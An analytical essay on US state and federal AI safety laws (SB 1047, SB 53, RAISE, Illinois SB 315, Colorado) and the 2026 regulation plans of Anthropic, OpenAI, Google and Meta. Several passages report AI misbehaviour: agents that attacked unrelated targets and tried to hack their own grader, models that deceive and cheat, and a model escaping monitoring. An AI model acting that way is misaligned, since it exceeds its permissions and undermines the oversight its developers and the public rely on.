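The theory that large AI companies support regulation to entrench themselves fits this case poorly. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies, and Andreessen Horowitz expected it to benefit big technology firms. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had good reason to support the bill if they had expected the same, but all three opposed it.

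Anthropic is the only large developer for which entrenchment is a plausible motive. Courts judging reasonable care would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, and Anthropic had been the first to adopt such a policy. But it also asked that the state be able to raise the compute threshold over time, which would have exempted more competitors.

Risk targeting is a better explanation for Anthropic's position. The company judged the final bill worthwhile even though it would bear the costs itself and had won only about half of what it wanted. But that judgment was lukewarm, and it came after Anthropic had helped weaken the bill's enforcement. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates", a harsher description than it had given Newsom.

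The law Musk supported would also soon have applied to his own company. This is some evidence that he was sincere, but cautious support from one man is a much smaller commitment than a year of audits.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the industry's main arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

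Newsom objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill, he said, imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them.

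Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is a reason to add rules for them, and his veto left both large and small models without the bill's duties. His point about uses is weaker, because rules for critical decisions do not cover weapon-building, and a model that writes emails for one customer can plan a cyberattack for another. The duties also concerned catastrophic harm, not the quality of everyday tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

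Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, which showed some commitment to regulating how AI is used. But he never had to decide whether to sign AB 2930, which came much closer to the broad AI law his veto message seemed to recommend. According to KQED, the bill would originally have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author then withdrew it.

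Newsom's later decisions suggest that his argument about uses was largely a convenient reason to veto the bill. He convened a working group on frontier models, not on high-risk uses. Its best-known leader was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047 whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025 he signed SB 53, another law that selects models by computing power rather than use.

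SB 53 met one of Newsom's objections, because it followed the working group's study of the evidence. It was also much lighter than SB 1047, with no compulsory audits or shutdown duty. The burden on the industry was probably his main concern in 2024. Earlier in the month he vetoed SB 1047, he told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

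## State frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 beside Colorado's broad law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws apply only to frontier developers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

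Colorado took the other approach in May 2024, when it adopted a broad law on discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it and then replaced it before it applied.

### What the three frontier laws require

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased models from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

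The law sets no standard for the framework's contents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

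Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California, but the law defines these narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report it. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

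SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. The table compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
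| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on catastrophic risk | None | Yes, for the same staff |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York law that Hochul signed is less strict than earlier versions. It omits the whistleblower protections and the penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations, that were in the version the California committee reviewed in September 2025. It also omits a requirement for outside evaluation, which CSIS reports was in an early version and met fierce opposition.

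Illinois went further than the other two states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

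From January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with a state agency to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is a form of registration, which Altman had offered the Senate in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a company can file one without passing a safety test.

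### What SB 53 lost before it passed

SB 53 was also stricter for part of 2025. The committee analysis lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. CSIS found that this requirement had entered the bill only in July.
- They raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
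- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department now makes recommendations each year instead, and only the legislature can act on them.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers who find a danger are not protected.

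The committee does not identify who asked for each change. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, thanked the bill's author for reducing the detail required in frameworks and transparency reports, so they had probably asked for that. They still thought a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. The passages of the letter the committee quotes do not mention audits or the attorney general.

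The three groups are unlikely to have asked for the higher revenue threshold, because they opposed selecting developers by size at all. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. The governor's working group had made the same point, which is sound. The entrenchment explanation also predicts this argument, since CCIA's members include large developers and the exemption helps their smaller rivals. But the California Chamber had called SB 1047 beyond repair the year before, so its complaint about a gap in SB 53 may not have been a sincere request for a wider law.

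Losing the attorney general's power may matter more over time than losing the audits. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, California cannot cover those models until the legislature passes another bill, which the industry can also lobby over.

### Whether the laws only write down existing practice

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. This is largely true of the two main documents the law requires, because these companies already published safety frameworks and model cards. The law lets a developer use its model card as the required report.

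The laws still change what happens when a company breaks its own safety commitments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test to release a model sooner. Before SB 53, this would mainly have embarrassed the company, if outsiders learned of it at all. Now skipping the test is a violation, and so is making a false statement about it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report the violation to the attorney general.

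Under SB 53, a developer can avoid the violation by first changing its framework to drop the promised test, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety programs, but the law still allows such cuts if companies disclose them.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3%. A violation would probably damage the company's reputation more than its finances.

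Other duties go beyond voluntary practice. A company can leave an embarrassing incident out of a voluntary model card, but these laws require it to report the incident to the state. The committee noted that model cards vary widely in detail, so the laws may also require more of less careful developers than of Anthropic. The Illinois audit is the clearest addition because it gives someone outside the company a right to see the unredacted record. The claim that the laws only codify existing practice is therefore mostly right about California and New York's frameworks, but it will be wrong about Illinois once the audits begin.

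### Which companies supported the frontier laws

Anthropic was the only large frontier developer to register a position on SB 53 under its own name. The committee listed it as a supporter, along with unions, children's groups and AI safety organizations. The opponents were trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. A company may not agree with every position its trade association takes, but membership also lets it oppose a bill without registering its own opposition.

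Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives, because the company said it already met the law's duties. Its support for the Illinois law is better evidence, because that law added a burden. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI also supported the Illinois law. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

This was a considerable change for OpenAI. It had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits, partly because companies would face different laws in different states. The Illinois law partly meets that objection because its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk are nearly identical to California's. It is also much lighter than SB 1047 and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

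OpenAI's support for a second Illinois bill, SB 3444, counts against a generous reading. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill would free frontier developers from liability when their AI caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The exemption would cover harm from biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

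Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could satisfy at least some of SB 3444's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice, so it might have gained protection from lawsuits over a catastrophe in return for something it was already doing, which fits deflection well.

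Anthropic's opposition fits its position on SB 1047, when it preferred liability to detailed precautions. OpenAI's backing for SB 3444 lends some support to the view of the SB 1047 sponsor who thought the industry feared liability most.

### How Colorado delayed its broad law

Besides the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required companies to assess their AI systems and tell people when a system helped make an important decision about them. The attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

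Technology companies objected at once, and legislators agreed to revise the act before it took effect. They failed to do so in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put the act on the agenda of an August special session called mainly to fix the state budget.

Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* quotes an Axios Denver analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill. Colorado has 100 legislators. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several lobbyists. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session?*, attributed all 150 to the technology industry. That overstates the industry's share, because the count included health care companies and apparently anyone else who hired a lobbyist for the bill.

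Legislators thought they had a deal on Sunday 24 August, but it had collapsed by the next morning. A critic quoted in the Kiowa County Press said the technology industry had abandoned the compromise overnight. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, confirmed that the group was dissatisfied and said the proposed deal "fell short". The act's main author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, gave up and amended his bill so that it only moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

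Representative Brianna Titone withdrew as a sponsor and asked colleagues to vote against the delay. She said big technology companies "do not want any liability", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The House passed the delay 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Representative Michael Carter, who had run a competing bill with industry backing, wanted "some breathing room" to get the law right, according to KUNC (2025).

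### What replaced the Colorado act

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the 2024 act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May. Rodriguez told CBS News that his original law had been "pretty aggressive".

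Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also drops the required impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms. This is a large change for a woman whom biased hiring software scores too low. An assessment might have exposed the bias before she applied.

The new law instead gives her rights after the decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the employer must tell her that it uses the software and, if it rejects her, explain the software's role within 30 days. She can correct factual errors in her data and ask for a person to review the decision. Correcting the data will not help if it is already accurate and the software scores women lower. Human review might help, but she has to ask for it, and a reviewer who sees only her application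 may not notice a pattern across thousands of others.

She can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act sets out how a court divides fault between the developer and the employer. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before going to court. The trade groups had asked for the same period in California but did not get it.

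Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) described the replacement as designed to appease the technology industry, and business lobbyists counted it as a major victory. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the state teachers' union also testified in favour at the first Senate hearing, alongside the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both wanted amendments. Civil rights groups may have thought the bill was good in itself, or may have preferred a weaker law to one that a court had blocked and the industry would keep fighting.

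The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In October, Crenshaw asked the attorney general, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to start the duties in the state's rules no sooner than 12 months after their final publication (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Part of his complaint was fair, since companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them. But if the state had agreed, many of the detailed duties would still not have been in force in late 2027, more than three years after Colorado passed its first act.

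### Who fought the broad law

Some of the same organizations opposed both kinds of law. TechNet asked for changes to SB 53 and hired several lobbyists in Colorado. The Business Software Alliance rejected the Colorado compromise, and a group listed as the Business Software Association, apparently the same one, opposed SB 53. These associations resisted whichever bill was before them rather than preferring frontier rules to broad ones, and ordinary lobbying against regulation is enough to explain this.

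xAI fits the frontier-only pattern more closely. Musk gave SB 1047 cautious support, and his company signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. It then went to court against Colorado's law on discrimination. xAI may have had good legal objections, but a company that cared only about catastrophic risk would have had little reason to bring the case. The lawsuit does not by itself show that xAI supports frontier rules *in order to* avoid broad ones, since a company can simply dislike one law and tolerate another.

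The lobbying figures do not show what OpenAI or Anthropic did in Colorado. The industry sought a later start and lighter duties under the state's broad law, and got both. This is still deflection in the sense of avoiding a more immediate rule, but the industry did not use frontier regulation to achieve it, and did not offer the state a frontier law in exchange for dropping the broad one.

### Why the modest bills passed

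CSIS concludes that the strictest frontier bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. SB 1047 and the early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act support this. Something similar seems to happen to broad laws, even after a governor has signed them, as in Colorado.

All three explanations of company behaviour are compatible with the finding, since a law that mirrors a company's own practice costs it little.

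The frontier laws may also have survived, while Colorado's did not, for the simpler reason that fewer organizations had cause to lobby against them. SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of very rich companies, at least one of which wanted the law. Colorado's act applied to employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and schools as well as the companies that sold them software, and few of these organizations had a strong safety program. Frontier laws would have this political advantage even if no company had promoted them as an alternative.

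Illinois is a partial exception to CSIS's finding, because it passed the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The timing may have helped. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and CSIS reports that this made even the Trump administration more concerned about frontier safety. Support from the two best-known developers also helped.

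Other states have not yet followed Illinois in requiring audits. CSIS found that Michigan's bill would require them but was not close to approval in mid-2026. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would leave audits optional, as California does, and require a developer only to disclose whether it had used an outside auditor.

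## The regulation plans AI companies published in 2026

In June 2026, a month before Illinois adopted its audit law, three developers published plans for what Congress should do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) later that month. Each company wrote its own plan, so these documents are a fairly direct record of what each was willing to request, although publishing a request required little of them.

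The table compares the three plans. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | More than 10^25 FLOP of training, plus large AI revenue or research spending | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given | 10^26 FLOP at first, then a capability test |
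| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer, CAISI and certified private assessors | The developer, with auditors checking its procedures |
| Who can block a release | A government agency, under one of several options | Nobody outside the company | No explicit power; the developer attests that it followed its own rules |
| State frontier laws | Remain unless a federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's plan | Give way once a federal framework is in place | The federal government should lead on national security |
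| Ordinary uses of AI | States stay free to regulate them | States keep areas such as youth protection | Existing law, with a few new federal rules |

These differences matter most when a company and its testers disagree. Suppose tests shortly before launch show that a new model substantially helps users make a biological weapon, and the company wants to release it anyway.

### Anthropic's agency with a power to block

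Anthropic would limit the rules to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. They would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas the state laws set fixed maximums.

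The independent evaluator in Anthropic's plan would do more than the auditor in Illinois, who checks only compliance. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. To keep companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

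Anthropic offers legislators options for blocking models. Under the main one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

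In the biological weapon case, the agency might act too late, because the finding that triggers its power concerns models "as deployed" and no provision requires an evaluator to clear each model before launch. A developer could release the dangerous model and then face a ban on the next one.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. Legislators who copied the framework's main option would pass a weaker law than the one he describes.

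The framework also includes possible limits on the agency. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so government scientists who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing if the evaluator disagreed. Amodei says such limits would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The same week, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two models, which showed that his fear was reasonable.

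Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model settled that question. His explanation is consistent with what Anthropic said about SB 1047. The company asked for heavier rules as the evidence of danger grew.

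### Amodei's essay and the framework on ordinary AI

Two passages in Anthropic's June documents seem to conflict. In the essay, Amodei writes that for downstream applications of AI he is "more worried about the regulatory apparatus slowing down progress" than about its failure to address important risks. A reader could take this as an argument against laws such as Colorado's on hiring. But in the framework, Anthropic says federal law should not displace state rules on anything outside frontier safety.

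In context, the first passage is narrower than its wording suggests. It appears in a section about fields that AI may speed up, such as medicine, energy and materials science, and Amodei develops only one example, drug approval. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants agencies to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. He does not mention hiring, credit or policing, but the phrase "downstream applications" is broad, and a lobbyist could easily quote it against a hiring law.

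The second passage is the better evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress because it comes from the legislative proposal. Under the proposal, Congress could preempt state law only after enacting a federal regime at least as strong as the framework, and only for the specific functions that regime took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. State lawsuits would still be allowed, and complying with the federal rules would not shield a company from liability. Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for "surgical" preemption that leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states.

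These terms are almost exactly what risk targeting predicts. A company that wanted frontier rules in order to escape broad ones would have asked for nearly the opposite. Still, Anthropic proposes only not to interfere with the states, which is much less than supporting a state law on hiring. It promised substantial financial backing for its proposals on frontier testing and job displacement, but made no similar promise for laws against discrimination.

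Amodei's concerns extend beyond catastrophe. He suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that keep their staff, and perhaps a basic income, which could be partly funded by taxes on "relevant companies", presumably including Anthropic.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. In the biological weapon case, CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer could release the model as long as it published the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

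In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse a licence, and in 2025 he doubted that official standards were necessary. OpenAI's 2026 plan falls between these positions. Pielemeier and colleagues, who worked from OpenAI's later statements, found that the company had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. However, OpenAI had already said in its June blueprint that CAISI should not have this power.

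Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a clause-by-clause critique with the same title as OpenAI's plan, concludes that the plan's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory, because a published warning does not stop a release and a later lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would have the least influence when it was busiest. Khan would prefer a limited extension when CAISI is late. Khan also grants that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, and that this is a legitimate aim.

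OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". States would first pass similar frontier laws, Congress would turn them into a national framework, and the federal law would then preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan worries most about the order of events, because Congress can abolish state rules with one sentence of legislation, while CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would replace them. OpenAI says the federal framework should be in place before preemption, so the danger is mostly that Congress would preempt state laws and neglect the rest of the plan.

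In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, named three essential elements the company wanted from states in the meantime: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. This is more than California or New York requires. But he warned that further provisions risked "policy creep" and that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. OpenAI was in effect asking states to limit their own laws before Congress did so. By this standard, a state that wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, would be going too far.

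OpenAI's plan would leave Colorado's hiring law in place because the law does not regulate frontier safety. The company's examples of what states should work on are youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it suggested that states legislate on bias in hiring, but neither the blueprint nor Lehane's essay repeats the suggestion. The omission is weak evidence of deflection, since the company was only giving examples.

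OpenAI also wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Two months earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may not consider a conditional shield a blanket one. Khan points out that the blueprint leaves open whether a company could defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the framework, a defense that Anthropic's plan rules out.

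### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It is modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google argues that FARO could attract experts by paying market salaries. This would be a serious advantage, given how small the EU's model evaluation unit is.

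In the biological weapon case, the developer would attest to FARO before release that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risks. Once a year, auditors would use a predefined set of documents to check whether it had followed that framework. The company could fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go only to FARO. The public would therefore learn less under Google's initial rules than under the Illinois law, which requires a published version of the report.

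Google says that audits of the models themselves could follow once FARO has validated standards. It is less clear how binding the first-stage audits would be. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described them as "voluntary". A voluntary audit of procedures, with a confidential result, would add little to what large developers already do.

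Google's plan also defines the frontier narrowly. It would replace the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test leaves out loss of control, which OpenAI and Anthropic both include among the main risks.

For ordinary AI, Google would mostly rely on existing law, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It also wants some new federal rules, which would require chatbots not to claim to be people, to direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services, and not to use game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use by children. Google supports meaningful human oversight of critical employment decisions but does not propose a requirement to check hiring software for bias.

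Some of Google's other proposals would help its business. The company wants Congress to require watermarks like SynthID, which Google developed, and wants training on publicly available web data to remain protected as fair use.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily share models with a FINRA-style body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for deception as well as cyber and biological dangers, and formal rules could follow if the testing worked. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Google's June paper does not include that power.

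Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block endorsed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis basically agreed on a rough framework, including bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. Their companies agreed on outside testing, but OpenAI had said six weeks earlier that CAISI should not block releases, so they still disagreed about what should happen when a model fails a test.

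The wide support for Hassabis's plan is weak evidence of companies' motives, because they give up little by endorsing a body that they would fund and that would begin with voluntary testing. Yew and Judge's account of companies steering regulators towards standards the industry controls fits FARO better than it fits Anthropic's plan, although the supervising agency could in principle overrule the industry.

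### Zuckerberg's rejection of review before release

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his own essay in August. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he rejects the premise of review before release and thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Hassabis's testing period could last about that long. Zuckerberg offered instead to give the government models and technical staff while the models were still being trained. Officials might learn about a dangerous ability earlier than under the other plans, but Meta would still decide whether to release the model.

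Zuckerberg did accept a check that Meta chose for itself. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them.

Zuckerberg argues that the biggest risk from AI is a single entity with too much control. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, which would favour large institutions over individuals. If he is right, an agency that can withhold a model might increase the danger. Anthropic takes a milder version of this worry seriously, so it includes limits on the agency it proposes.

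The argument also suits Meta's business. Zuckerberg announced at the same time that Meta would publish the weights (trained parameters) of two models, which lets anyone run a copy. An order to restrict such a model after release would have little effect, so review before release matters most for models like these. The argument is consistent with Meta's opposition to SB 1047 and its refusal to sign the EU's code.

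### From testing models to slowing development

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They stopped short of asking for a slowdown. Many of the signatories presumably stood to gain financially from faster progress, so the letter is good evidence of sincere fear inside the companies, though weaker evidence of what their leaders believed.

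In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and went further, saying that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

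He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
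2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

He added that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so the second step is consistent with both entrenchment and risk targeting. Altman and Musk, who run competing companies, still responded favourably, which counts somewhat against the idea that the plan served only Anthropic. But they had not yet committed to giving anything up.

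#### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would turn much of this into law. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

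1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
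5. Developers could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle calls for a compulsory wait before a model can help build its successor, so that people have time to examine it. If each model immediately helps to build a better one, AI may improve too quickly for people to check it.

The plan is stricter than Anthropic's June framework in several ways. The power to block would cover training inside the company, where a dangerous model might cause harm before release. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so states could pass stricter rules even on frontier safety. In June, Anthropic had accepted limited preemption of state rules on frontier safety.

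Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and moved technical staff from capabilities to safety and security. These steps are better evidence than the proposed law that Anthropic is targeting risk, because Anthropic lost time and sales without restricting its rivals. Amodei noted that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a considerable delay.

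The sacrifice was limited. Amodei called the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading that day. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, while the law it wants would require a wait at least four times as long. A company that sincerely supported the longer wait might well refuse to wait 90 days while its competitors waited none, but so could a company that mainly wanted to slow its competitors.

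### Who should write the rules and set the pace

In June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's plan would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, became the best-known accuser. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

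Sacks had already replied to the September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that he told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He preferred to discipline developers through product liability rather than an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

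The first point is a fair challenge, and Anthropic partly met it with its November steps. But the difference between 14 days and 90 suggests that a company racing its competitors will do little on its own. Product liability is compatible with Anthropic's plan, which preserves state lawsuits, but liability alone offers little protection against an engineered pandemic.

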